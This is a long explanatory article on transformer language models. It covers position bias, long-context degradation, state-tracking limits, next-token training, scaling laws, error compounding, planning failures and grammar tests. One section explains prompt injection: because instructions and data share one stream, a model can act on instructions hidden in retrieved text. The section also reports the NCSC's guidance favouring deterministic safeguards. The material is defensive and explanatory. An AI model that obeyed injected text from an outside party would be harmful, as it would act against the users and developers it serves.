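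### Why the middle of a text is at a disadvantage

In 2023 Nelson Liu and colleagues gave language models a set of documents, one of which contained the answer to a question, and varied that document's position. The models did best when it came first or last and worst when it was in between. Liu and colleagues called this effect "lost in the middle".

Causal masking and residual connections both contribute, and a three-token text shows how. In an untrained network, attention scores are close to zero, so each position takes a roughly equal average of itself and everything before it. After one layer, each token makes up a third of the last position's vector. The second layer averages the vectors from the first, where the first token is part of all three and the last token is part of only one. The first, second and third tokens then make up 61%, 28% and 11% of the last position's vector. More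 layers increase the first token's advantage.

The residual stream adds weight to the end of the text, because each position also keeps its own vector. If every layer averages the old vector and the attention result, the first, middle and last tokens have shares of 32%, 24% and 44% after two layers, so the middle token now has the smallest share.

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, worked this out for long texts. With H layers and no residual connections, the influence of a token a fraction x of the way through the text is

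[ln(1/x)]^(H−1) / (H−1)!

For two layers, this gives 2.3 a tenth of the way through the input, 0.69 at the middle and 0.11 at nine tenths. Residual connections add a spike at the last token. Chowdhury then measured how strongly the vector at the last position responded to a change in each input token in an untrained 24-layer network, Qwen2-0.5B. The ranking of positions had a correlation of 0.99 with the theoretical ranking, and switching off rotary encoding made almost no difference. The trained version kept the U-shape but had sharp peaks where one document ended and another began.

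Chowdhury calls the U-shape "an architectural certainty" only for a network before training, and does not claim that training can't overcome it. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) adds a third factor, the tendency of many position encodings to favour recent tokens. It also lets the balance between attention and the residual stream vary from layer to layer, as it does in trained models. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, the average distance between predicted and measured influence was 0.09, compared with 0.62 for a theory without residual connections. The profiles were often U-shaped, but the paper does not claim that they have to be. *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (Huan and Yuan, 2026) shows that neither masking nor residual connections alone force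 a U-shape, and gives conditions that are sufficient to produce one.

These positions conflict less than they appear to, because Chowdhury assumes random parameters, which make attention nearly uniform, while the other two theories allow for parameters that training might produce. The architecture therefore seems to put the middle of the input at a disadvantage before training, which training may or may not correct. All three theories also describe how sensitive one vector is to another, not whether the model answers correctly.

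Training seems to have corrected much of the effect of position on easy retrieval. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, by hiding a sentence at eleven positions in long texts. Position made no notable difference. It did matter when the models had to copy a long run of one repeated word containing a single odd word. They placed the odd word most accurately when it came near the beginning.

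### Losses from length itself

Every model in Chroma's study got worse as its input grew, even though the tasks stayed equally simple. The decline was faster when the question had less wording or meaning in common with the sentence containing its answer, and when the text contained similar but wrong sentences. In another test, the models answered questions about a user's past conversations much better when given about 300 tokens of relevant excerpts than when given the full history of about 113,000 tokens. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, replied that the full history did not give the dates of a gardening workshop and a tomato planting, although it did. Chroma works on retrieval software, which selects short excerpts for a model to read, so it has a commercial interest in this result. It published its code and does not claim to know the cause.

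Long inputs can make a model less accurate even when it can find the relevant passage. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* by placing a problem at the start of the input, the question at the end, and irrelevant essays in between. They separately asked the model to recite the problem and the question. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 exam problems without error, but its accuracy in answering them was 24.2% lower than with short inputs.

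Du and colleagues then replaced the essays with blank spaces, and accuracy still fell, even when they masked the filler completely so that no head could give it any weight. Dilution cannot explain the masking result, because the model attended to the same tokens as in the short version, only further apart. But accuracy also dropped when they moved the problem next to the question and left the filler in front of both, so distance cannot be the whole explanation and more than one mechanism is probably at work.

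Small open models had the largest losses. With 30,000 spaces inserted, OpenAI's GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics but none on a simple addition task, and a Gemini model's mathematics score rose. Du and colleagues suggest having the model recite the relevant passage, then solve the problem from a short prompt that contains the recited passage. This raised GPT-4o's score by up to 4% on a standard long-context test.

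More recent models still lose accuracy on long inputs, but by different amounts. *ATLAS* (2026) covers 26 models at lengths from 8,000 to a million tokens. Some lost only 5 to 15 points between 128,000 tokens and a million. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 12 points between 128,000 and 256,000, and Zhipu AI's GLM-4.7 fell from 30.1 to 7.0 over the same range. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) reports results for GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, among others, on synthetic tasks of 128,000 tokens. Several models did well on the basic versions, but scores fell sharply as the tasks became harder at the same length. A buyer can therefore learn from the advertised context window how much text a model accepts, but little about how well it will use that text for a particular job.

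### A fixed number of steps per token

Some questions require a long chain of small updates. If a ball is under one of five cups and someone swaps two cups at a time, the ball's final position depends on every swap that moved it, in order. A program would store the ball's current position and update it after each swap. A transformer processes all the swaps at once, and the last token's vector goes through the same number of layers whether there are ten swaps or ten thousand.

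In 2020 Michael Hahn gave an early proof of a related limit for parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. Changing any single digit changes the answer, but in a softmax transformer with bounded scores, changing one of n digits alters the final vector by an amount that shrinks roughly as 1/n. As the string grows, the probability the model assigns to the right answer therefore approaches 50%. This is another case of dilution, in a task where every token matters equally. In 2022, however, David Chiang and Peter Cholak constructed by hand a transformer that computes parity at any length, using the step that rescales the vectors to magnify the small difference.

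William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved more broadly in 2023 that constant-depth threshold circuits can reproduce any transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision. These circuits are networks of simple gates, some of which check whether most of their inputs are on, and they have a fixed number of stages however long the input is. Computer scientists widely believe, but have not proved, that such circuits cannot track arbitrary swaps of five objects over unlimited lengths. If they are right, no such transformer can do so in a single pass.

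The proof assumes that each number in the calculation has on the order of log n bits, or about 20 bits for a million tokens. That is enough to represent a token's position or a weight of one millionth. The proof needs some limit on precision because a number with unlimited digits could hold the entire text, and the bound would fail. This limit is reasonable because real models do most of their arithmetic with numbers of 16 bits or fewer.

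The bound applies only as the number of swaps grows without limit, so a 40-layer model could still follow more than 40 swaps. One layer could combine neighbouring swaps into pairs, the next could combine the pairs into fours, and 20 such layers would cover a million swaps. But gradient descent would have to find parameters that do this, and the theorem gives no reason to think it will.

Chain of thought, in which the model writes intermediate steps before its answer, removes the bound. Each written token becomes part of the input for the next, so it starts another pass through all the layers. With 1,000 written tokens, a 40-layer model can perform up to 40,000 layer steps in sequence instead of 40. In the cup game, the model can write down the ball's position after each swap, so it needs only the last position and the next swap to find the new position. In 2024 Merrill and Sabharwal proved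 that transformers can carry out any process with a fixed set of states, such as this game, if the number of written steps grows in proportion to the input's length. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of the length, transformers can solve every problem that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time. The proof again uses precision that grows with log n, and it shows that suitable parameters exist but not that training finds them.

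Written steps also use tokens, and each one may contain an error. A model that performs each update correctly 99.9% of the time has less than a 1% chance of completing 5,000 updates without a mistake.

*LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tests current models on recall, where the answer is somewhere in the text, and on state tracking, where the model has to compute the answer by applying a series of changes. The state-tracking tasks include swapping cups, moving coins between piles, and matching buy and sell orders in a simulated market. At 512,000 tokens, models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 scored close to the maximum on recall, but on those three state-tracking tasks they were often no better than simple baselines such as random guessing, and sometimes worse.

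Models that reason in writing before they answer often did worse than the base models they were built from. Yen and colleagues found that the reasoning models tended to use up their token allowance without making much progress, or to oversimplify the task. This is unsurprising, because they had about 16,000 extra tokens. If a swap takes ten tokens to describe, an input of 512,000 tokens contains about 51,000 swaps, too many to record individually in that space.

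Yen and colleagues also told the models not to solve the tasks with code, because many real situations are too loosely structured for it. A short program can track the cups perfectly, so an agent that can run one doesn't need to follow the swaps itself. The result is most relevant to work that can't be handed to a program, such as keeping track of who has agreed to what over months of correspondence.

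### Instructions and data in the same stream

An assistant's input usually starts with the developer's instructions, followed by the user's request and any retrieved web pages, e-mails or files. Marker tokens show where each part begins, but the network processes everything as one sequence, with the same parameters for every token. The causal mask prevents tokens from attending to later ones, but no comparable mask makes the network give the developer's instructions more authority than the text of a retrieved web page.

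Developers train models to follow the standing instructions over any instructions in a retrieved document. This priority is a learned tendency, and it can fail on text unlike the training examples. Security specialists use the term prompt injection for cases where a model treats text from an outside party as an instruction and acts on it.

Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued guidance on prompt injection on 8 December 2025. The name suggests a comparison with SQL injection, an older weakness in which a website's database runs text typed by a visitor as if it were a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* describes the NCSC's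 view that the comparison is a mistake. Language models do not enforce any such separation, and TechRadar's *Prompt injection attacks might 'never be properly mitigated' UK NCSC warns* reports the agency's warning that there may never be a complete fix.

A designer could label every token with its source. That might make the distinction easier to learn, but the parameters would still determine how much the label affected the output. Blocking all influence from retrieved text would enforce the distinction, but the assistant could no longer summarise a document or answer questions about it. Users also often want a model to follow instructions in a document, such as the setup steps in a program's manual.

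The NCSC's guidance, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, tells designers to treat a language model as "inherently confusable" and to limit what the system around it can do. If the model can call tools, they should assume that an attacker could do anything that direct access to those tools would allow. The NCSC recommends relying more on deterministic safeguards, meaning fixed rules that ordinary software applies outside the model, than on attempts to keep malicious text out. For instance, an airline's refund agent might pass each request to a payment system that checks the booking and rejects any amount above the fare paid. An engineer can specify and test that check by conventional methods, and it works the same way whatever text the model has read. It would not stop the agent from approving a refund that is within the fare but against the airline's policy, unless the software also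 enforced that part of the policy.

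## How next-token prediction trains the model and generates text

The worked example at "cabinet" used invented numbers to give "are" a probability of 81%. A real model gets its numbers from pretraining, which adjusts every parameter to lower a single loss. For a text of T tokens, that loss is

L = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the token that actually comes at position t, p is the probability the model gave it after processing the tokens before it, and log is the natural logarithm. This is the cross-entropy loss. If the text continues with "are" and the model gave "are" a probability of 0.8, the loss at that position is −log 0.8, or 0.22. If the model gave it 0.1, the loss is 2.30, and if it gave it one in a million, 13.8.

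Gradient descent needs the slope of this loss with respect to each token's score. For the token that came next, the slope is its probability minus one, and for every other token it is the probability itself. If "are" has a probability of 0.8, its slope is −0.2. At 0.1 the slope is −0.9, so the score is pushed up four and a half times as strongly. Training lowers the scores of "is" and "of", and lowers the more probable one further. The training software then works backwards through the layers to find how each parameter affected these scores. It may change W_Q and W_K so that a head gives "keys" more weight, or W_V so that the plural signal is stronger. It may also make a change that helps only with this phrase. Training favours the general rule only because that rule also lowers the loss on thousands of other sentences.

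### Matching the text, and what the loss leaves out

Researchers call this kind of training self-supervision, since the text supplies its own answers. But writers may continue the same words differently. Suppose that in a large collection of text, "The train leaves at" continues with "noon" 60% of the time, "six" 30% and "dawn" 10%. A model that gives exactly these probabilities has an average loss of 0.90. A model that puts 98% on "noon" and 1% on each of the others has an average loss of 1.85, although "noon" is the best single guess. In general,

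average loss = H(q) + KL(q ‖ p)

where q is the distribution in the text and p is the model's. H(q), the entropy, measures how much the text itself varies, and no model can reduce it. The KL term measures the mismatch between the two distributions. It is never negative, and it is zero only when p equals q. Minimising the loss therefore means reproducing the proportions found in the text. Most long passages occur only once, so the model has to estimate those proportions from similar passages.

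The training loss does not measure whether a statement is true. If 10% of the sentences that begin "The capital of Australia is" continue with "Sydney", the loss is lowest when the model gives "Sydney" a probability of 10%, which is one way that confident falsehoods, known as hallucinations, arise. The loss also does not measure how much harm an error could do. If a leaflet reads "The maximum dose is 10 mg" and the model gives "10" a probability of 0.5, the loss for that token is 0.69 whether the other half goes to "ten" or to "100". The loss does not depend on the writer's purpose either, so a token in a safety manual counts the same as a token in a joke. Developers can change the balance between kinds of text by choosing which texts to include, and they can use a different measure of success in post-training.

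### Scaling laws

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss on unseen text falls in a regular way as developers add parameters, data or computation. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) gives the relationship for parameters as

L(N) ≈ (N_c / N)^α + L_∞

where N is the number of parameters, N_c and α are constants fitted to experiments, and L_∞ is the loss that would remain however large the model became. If α were 0.1, a model with ten times as many parameters would lose about a fifth of the loss above L_∞, and another tenfold increase would remove a fifth of what was left.

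These seemingly small gains accumulate over a text. Lowering the loss by ΔL per word makes a text of n words e^(nΔL) times more probable (*Deep Learning for Physicists*, 2026). For 1,000 words, an improvement of 0.01 per word makes the text about 22,000 times more probable. According to the same book, scaling laws are influential because they hold over many orders of magnitude, which lets developers use small models to predict the loss of a large one.

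Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues repeated the analysis in 2022 and concluded that parameters and training tokens should grow at the same rate. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher, which was trained with the same amount of computation on a quarter of the data. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the rule of thumb is about 20 tokens per parameter. Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations for N parameters and D tokens, so training Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens took about 6 × 10²³ operations.

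Developers now often exceed that ratio on purpose. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 1,900 tokens per parameter, because a small model with extra training is cheaper to run for millions of users. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) finds that extra training has a further benefit when the developer plans to generate several answers to each question. Fresh text is also becoming scarce. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) extends the laws to repeated, paraphrased or distilled text by estimating how many fresh tokens each of these tokens is worth.

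Scaling laws are curves fitted to the results of past experiments. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* warns that their exponents may not be universal and that even the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the fitting. Even a perfect forecast of the loss would not be enough to predict what the model will be able to do. Suppose the average loss on a test of 10,000 tokens falls by 0.01. Every token may have become slightly easier to predict, or the loss may have fallen by 1 on each of 100 tokens and stayed the same on the rest. If those 100 tokens are the answers to sums, the model has learned some arithmetic, but this can't be seen from the average loss.

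*Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which only about 9% of the tokens in natural text depended strongly on distant context. The models' perplexity on those tokens (the exponential of the average loss) had a correlation of −0.96 with performance on other tasks, while the correlation for the remaining 91% was close to zero.

Abilities can also appear suddenly because of how people test them. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, consider a task with many steps, each of which the model gets right with probability p, where one mistake ruins the result. The number of steps it can complete with a success rate of s is

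H = ln s / ln p

For a success rate of 50%, this gives 69 steps at p = 0.99 and 693 at p = 0.999. On a task of 300 steps, raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the success rate from 5% to 74%. This would look like a new ability to someone who tested only the whole task, even though the success rate on single steps rose by less than one percentage point.

### Generating one token at a time

To generate text, the software runs the model on the prompt, draws one token from the resulting probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. It stops when it draws a special end token or reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. If "are" has a probability of 0.8, "on" has 0.3 after "are", and "the" has 0.5 after "are on", then "are on the" has a probability of 0.12.

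Choosing the most probable token at each step does not always produce the most probable text. Suppose the first token is "Yes" with a probability of 0.6 or "No" with a probability of 0.4. "Yes" has two equally likely continuations and "No" has only one, so each complete answer beginning with "Yes" has a probability of 0.3, while the one beginning with "No" has a probability of 0.4.

Writing one token at a time need not prevent planning. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, note that by the chain rule of probability, a sufficiently expressive next-token predictor can represent any distribution over texts, including one made up entirely of well-planned novels. Its probabilities for the opening sentence would have to reflect the ending. This does not show that training will produce such a predictor.

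During training, unlike generation, the model predicts each token from the original text rather than from its own earlier predictions. It may give "is" a probability of 14% after "The keys to the cabinet", but its next prediction still starts from "The keys to the cabinet are", because that is what the text contains. *Looking beyond the next token* (Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) explains that this practice, called teacher forcing, prevents early mistakes from disturbing later predictions and makes parallel training possible.

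During generation, however, the software may draw "is", and the model must then continue from "The keys to the cabinet is". Pretraining text contains plenty of human mistakes, but pretraining doesn't train the model to continue from its own. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) describes how one error shifts the probabilities of every token after it.

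### Do errors compound?

Yann LeCun, a former chief AI scientist at Meta, argues that generation of this kind has a built-in limit. If each token has a probability e of leaving the set of correct answers, the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is

(1 − e)ⁿ

If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, an answer of 100 tokens is correct 37% of the time, and one of 1,000 tokens almost never. PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar* reports that Yann LeCun was still calling auto-regressive LLMs "doomed" in September 2025. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he acknowledges that the independence of errors is "a very strong assumption".

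Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, identifies two more assumptions: that the error rate is the same at every position, and that the model can never recover. Recovery can make a large difference. Suppose each token has a 1% chance of taking a correct answer off course, and each token after that has a 10% chance of bringing it back. The answer is then on course about 91% of the time at both token 100 and token 10,000. Miranda proposes testing whether this recovery model or LeCun's formula better describes systems that check their own output, but reports no results.

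The formula also needs a clear definition of an error. Most questions have many acceptable answers, and using a synonym or ordering the points differently doesn't make an answer wrong. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* therefore counts an output as acceptable if it falls within a set distance of a reference answer. For a program, that distance could be the number of failed tests.

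Arbuzov and colleagues propose that a few key tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, account for most of the risk of error. If these make up 9% of a 1,000-token answer, have an error rate of 1% and are the only source of errors, the answer is correct 40% of the time, compared with 0.004% if every token had that error rate. The chance of a correct answer still falls exponentially with length, but about eleven times more slowly. To avoid exponential decline, they suppose that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the length of the text, or stops growing. They acknowledge that they have not fitted this model to data.

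When errors depend on one another, accuracy can also fall faster than LeCun's formula predicts. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total, a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. Most of the models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best model in this experiment, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being correct by turn 15. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, its chance would have taken 69 turns to fall below 50%.

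To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns. When the record was fully correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100. The more wrong totals the record contained, the less accurate the models became, including the larger ones. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because models are trained to predict the most likely continuation, and a record full of mistakes makes another mistake more likely.

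Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not show this effect, even when every earlier total was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may train a model to solve the task instead of continuing the pattern. They also note that the software removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model may have treated each turn as a new task. Telling an ordinary model to check its own answers did not fully solve the problem.

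Another test measured how many numbers the models could add in a single turn while being right at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could add no more than six. With reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, could add 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If GPT-5's errors were independent and it never corrected one, its result implies an error rate of about one in 10,000 steps. Errors therefore need not make long outputs impossible, but the error rate varies greatly between models and depends on whether they reason first.

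LeCun's formula fits best where a system cannot undo a mistake. A model can detect a calculation error a few lines later and redo the work, but generating more text will not restore a file that an agent has deleted or reverse a payment it has sent, even if the agent detects the mistake.

### A task that training fails to teach

The compounding argument assumes that the model has learned to predict each next token well and that it fails only because small errors add up. Bachmann and Nagarajan question that assumption. They designed a path-finding task that a model can fail at the first step, even after training on as many as 200,000 examples.

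The task uses a map with several separate arms leading out from a central point. Suppose the centre is 7 and the arms are 7→3→9→4 and 7→5→2→8. The prompt lists all the links in random order, followed by the start, 7, and the goal, 8. The correct answer is 7, 5, 2, 8. The path is easy to find by working backwards from 8, because only 2 leads to 8, only 5 leads to 2 and only 7 leads to 5.

Teacher forcing gives the model an easier way to predict most of the answer. When it has to predict 2, the correct 5 is already in its input, so it can look up the link that starts with 5. It can find 8 the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

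The lookup doesn't help with the first step, since 7 leads to both 3 and 5. To choose between them, the model has to trace the route back from the goal, but once it has learned the lookup, the later tokens no longer train it to do this. Only the first step still provides a training signal. If any part of the backward search is wrong, the model's choice of first step is no better than chance, so a partly correct search doesn't lower the loss. With ten candidate operations for each of five steps, gradient descent would have to find one combination among 100,000.

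The trained models behaved as this account predicts. Bachmann and Nagarajan tested them on new maps of the same shape as the training maps, with these results for GPT-2 Large, a pretrained model that they trained further on the task:

| Arms | Points per route | Random choice of arm | Standard training | Answer hidden | Answer reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 50% | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
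| 2 | 20 | 50% | 49.2% | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 5 | 20% | 19.4% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| 10 | 5 | 10% | 10.3% | 97.8% | 99.8% |

When Bachmann and Nagarajan gave the model a random first step, it followed that arm to its end almost every time, whether or not the arm led to the goal. Mamba, a recurrent model without self-attention, failed in the same way, which suggests that the training method caused the failure, not the transformer architecture.

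The table's last two columns show the results of removing the cause. In one version, they replaced the answer tokens in the model's input with uninformative ones, so it had to predict the whole route from the map alone. This worked for GPT-2 Large on most maps but was too hard for nearly all the models they trained from scratch. In the other version, they trained the model to write the route backwards from the goal, which removes the difficult first step.

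Addition has a similar structure, because the leading digit can depend on a carry from the far right. For example, changing 457 + 542 to 457 + 543 changes the answer from 999 to 1,000. Small models learned three-digit addition most efficiently with the digits reversed. Training with the answer hidden was also more efficient than standard training.

Bachmann and Nagarajan did not test very large models, and they say it is unclear whether ordinary text generation suffers from the problem. They conjecture that it affects stories, where a writer must settle on a twist before writing the scenes that prepare for it. A model trained to write out the backward search before it answers can avoid the problem. On maps like these, ordinary software could also check each answer and have the model try again, which would take about ten attempts with ten arms. Retrying would be much less practical for a plan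 with thousands of possible openings.

### Predicting several tokens at once

Multi-token prediction changes the training task directly. In one common version, the model has k sets of output scores instead of one, and they predict the next k tokens from the same position. The loss is the average over all of them:

L = −(1/T) Σₜ (1/k) Σₘ log pₘ(xₜ₊ₘ | x₁, …, xₜ)

where m runs from 1 to k. With k = 1, this is ordinary next-token prediction. After training, the software can ignore the extra outputs and generate one token at a time as usual.

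In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the path-finding test with two arms. Standard training stayed at 50% accuracy however much data they used, while predicting one extra token gave 100% after half a million examples. They analysed a very small transformer to see why. The extra output directly trained its first layer to attend to the goal, and the second layer could then find the point that leads to it, so the model learned to work backwards.

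They also built maps that branch at every point, which makes the lookup useless. On these maps, standard training improved with more data, as Bachmann and Nagarajan's explanation would suggest, but multi-token prediction still did better in most settings. Blocking the shortcut therefore accounts for only part of the benefit of multi-token prediction. On logic puzzles that require true-or-false values satisfying every condition, accuracy rose from 10.4% to 87.5% with seven predicted tokens. On Countdown, where the model combines given numbers to reach a target, it rose only from 60.3% to 64.9%.

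Developers have adopted multi-token training in large models, including DeepSeek-V3, but *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) found that it made models significantly worse at predicting the immediate next token. The paper proposes training the model to predict its own next internal vector instead. Models trained this way solved close to 100% of the path-finding problems at every size tested.

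Thankaraj and colleagues edited the training text, inserting a piece of the later route before the difficult first step, and left the model and the loss almost unchanged. On short routes, the models then reached 100% accuracy even with ordinary generation. With two arms and ten points per route, accuracy remained near 50% with ordinary generation but rose to 91% when the model wrote part of the route before starting.

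Better planning scores do not prove that a model has learned the rules of the task. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) cautions that models trained to predict several future tokens at once may still learn shortcuts that bypass those rules. Such a model could find the right route on most maps but follow a nonexistent link on another.

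## How prediction teaches grammar, style and learning from the prompt

Next-token prediction fails to teach Bachmann and Nagarajan's path-finding task because a simple lookup predicts most of the answer. English verb agreement has a similar shortcut, since a model that matched every verb to the most recent noun would usually be right. It would be wrong in "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", where the verb agrees with "keys", the head of its subject. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg used this sentence in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (2016) to explain why agreement tests a grasp of sentence structure. Any number of words can separate a verb from the head of its subject.

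Matching the verb to the latest noun fails often enough that a model can lower its loss by finding the subject instead. Linzen reports in *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?* (2018) that, in Wikipedia, 95% of the verbs that must agree with a subject have no noun of the opposite number between the subject and the verb, and only 0.25% have three or more. If the latest noun is misleading in the remaining 5%, a model that uses only that noun can get its average loss on the choice between singular and plural no lower than about 0.20. A model that finds the subject can bring this loss close to zero. Memorising phrases would not lower it as far, because most sentences are new.

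Even very simple networks can learn to find a verb's subject. According to *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024), Jeffrey Elman's 1991 recurrent models predicted only plural verbs, such as "feed", after "Boys who Fred chases", although the nearer noun, "Fred", is singular.

Models still do not quite learn subject-verb agreement as a textbook rule. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) reports that accuracy falls as the distance between subject and verb grows, and that it depends on which nouns and verbs the sentence contains. Noun frequency does not seem to explain the difference. People also make more mistakes over long distances in nonsense sentences, but the effect is smaller than in models. A better average loss does not guarantee better agreement either. Linzen describes comparisons in which models that gave higher probability to ordinary sentences were not consistently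 better at agreement in sentences with several distracting nouns.

### Testing grammar with pairs of sentences

The standard test of grammar is the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, which Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues introduced in *BLiMP* (2019). A minimal pair is two sentences with one small difference that makes one grammatical and the other ungrammatical. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) gives the example "Craig explored that grocery store" and "Craig explored that grocery stores". The model passes if it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence, so guessing would score 50%.

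BLiMP covers 67 phenomena in 12 broader categories, with 1,000 pairs for each phenomenon. Linguists wrote templates, software filled them with words, and people checked the results. *BLiMP* reports that the combined human judgements agreed with the labels 96.4% of the time. Templates make it easy to keep length and word frequencies similar within a pair. But Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues object in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) that the sentences often have implausible meanings and little structural variety.

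A high score is also a poor guide to how often a model will write the wrong form. In the worked example, "are" had a probability of 81% and "is" had 14%, which counts as a pass. Probabilities of 48% and 47% would also pass, although software that samples from them would write "is" almost half the time.

Models need a great deal of text to do well on such tests. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reviews models trained on no more than 100 million words. It cites an estimate that children hear about 50 million words by the age of five, when their grammar is close to an adult's. The best model scored 81% on BLiMP after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million, while individual people score close to 90%. GPT-2 trained on 100 million words reached only 75%. GPT-2 models barely beat chance at forming questions,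 and more text within this range did not help. Most of the models also went through their text several times, which a child cannot do. Bazin and colleagues conclude that the models neither refute nor prove the theory that children have an inborn bias towards certain grammars.

### What the probability of a sentence reveals

A grammatical sentence can be less probable than an ungrammatical one if few people would want to express what it means. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, separate the two influences with the formula

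P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) P(g | m) P(m)

where s is the sentence and the sum runs over every possible message m and both values of g. The value of g is 1 if the writer expresses the message grammatically and 0 if the writer makes an error.

GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge", because people seldom write about more than one moon. Suppose one sentence in a million reports that the moon emerges, one in a billion reports that several moons emerge, and writers get the verb wrong 1% of the time. "The moon emerge" then has a probability of about one in 100 million, ten times that of "The moons emerge".

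Minimal pairs work because the message is nearly the same in both sentences. If ε is the small probability of an error, then approximately

log P(grammatical) = log P(m)

log P(ungrammatical) = log P(m) + log ε + c

where c is a constant that depends on how many different errors are possible. Subtracting one line from the other removes the message, leaving only the effect of the error. This assumes that writers make errors about equally often whatever they want to express.

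Hu and colleagues tested the theory on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. As it predicts, when the grammatical sentence in a pair was improbable, the ungrammatical one usually was too, and this link weakened as their meanings diverged. The difference in log probability between the two sentences also correlated with the difference in how acceptable people found them. In English, this correlation was weaker for pairs that differed more in meaning, but the Chinese data showed no clear trend.

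The last test mixed all the English sentences together. GPT-2 and Meta's Llama-3-70B had been right on about 80% of the pairs, but no score based on probability separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences well in the mixed set. The AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one, never exceeded 0.75, even with corrections for sentence length and word frequency.

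Evelina Leivada and colleagues see this overlap as evidence against the whole method. They argue that a person can judge a sentence without seeing a nearly identical one, so if probability reflected grammaticality, some threshold should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Hu and colleagues reply that the overlap is expected when messages vary so much in probability. They also reject asking the model whether a sentence is grammatical, because the answer depends on whether the model has learned what "grammatical" means as well as the grammar itself.

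Their answer explains why a threshold fails, but it does not show that a model keeps grammar and meaning apart internally. Whether or not it does, using a sentence's probability to detect errors can flag an unusual but correct sentence and may miss a common mistake.

Hu and colleagues find it puzzling that models almost always write grammatical sentences when their probabilities separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences so poorly. Part of the explanation may be that generating text never involves comparing unrelated sentences. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model chooses between "are" and "is", which is much like comparing the two sentences in a minimal pair.

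### Where grammar sits in the network

In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of a model that respond to grammatical errors. They studied seven open-weight models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. They defined a unit as one entry of the residual stream after one layer. For each of BLiMP's phenomena, they selected the 1% of units whose size differed most between the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

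The selection was stable. When they split the pairs for a phenomenon in half and repeated the search on each half, 63% to 95% of the selected units were the same, depending on the phenomenon. When they assigned the labels at random to grammatical sentences, the overlap was about 1%.

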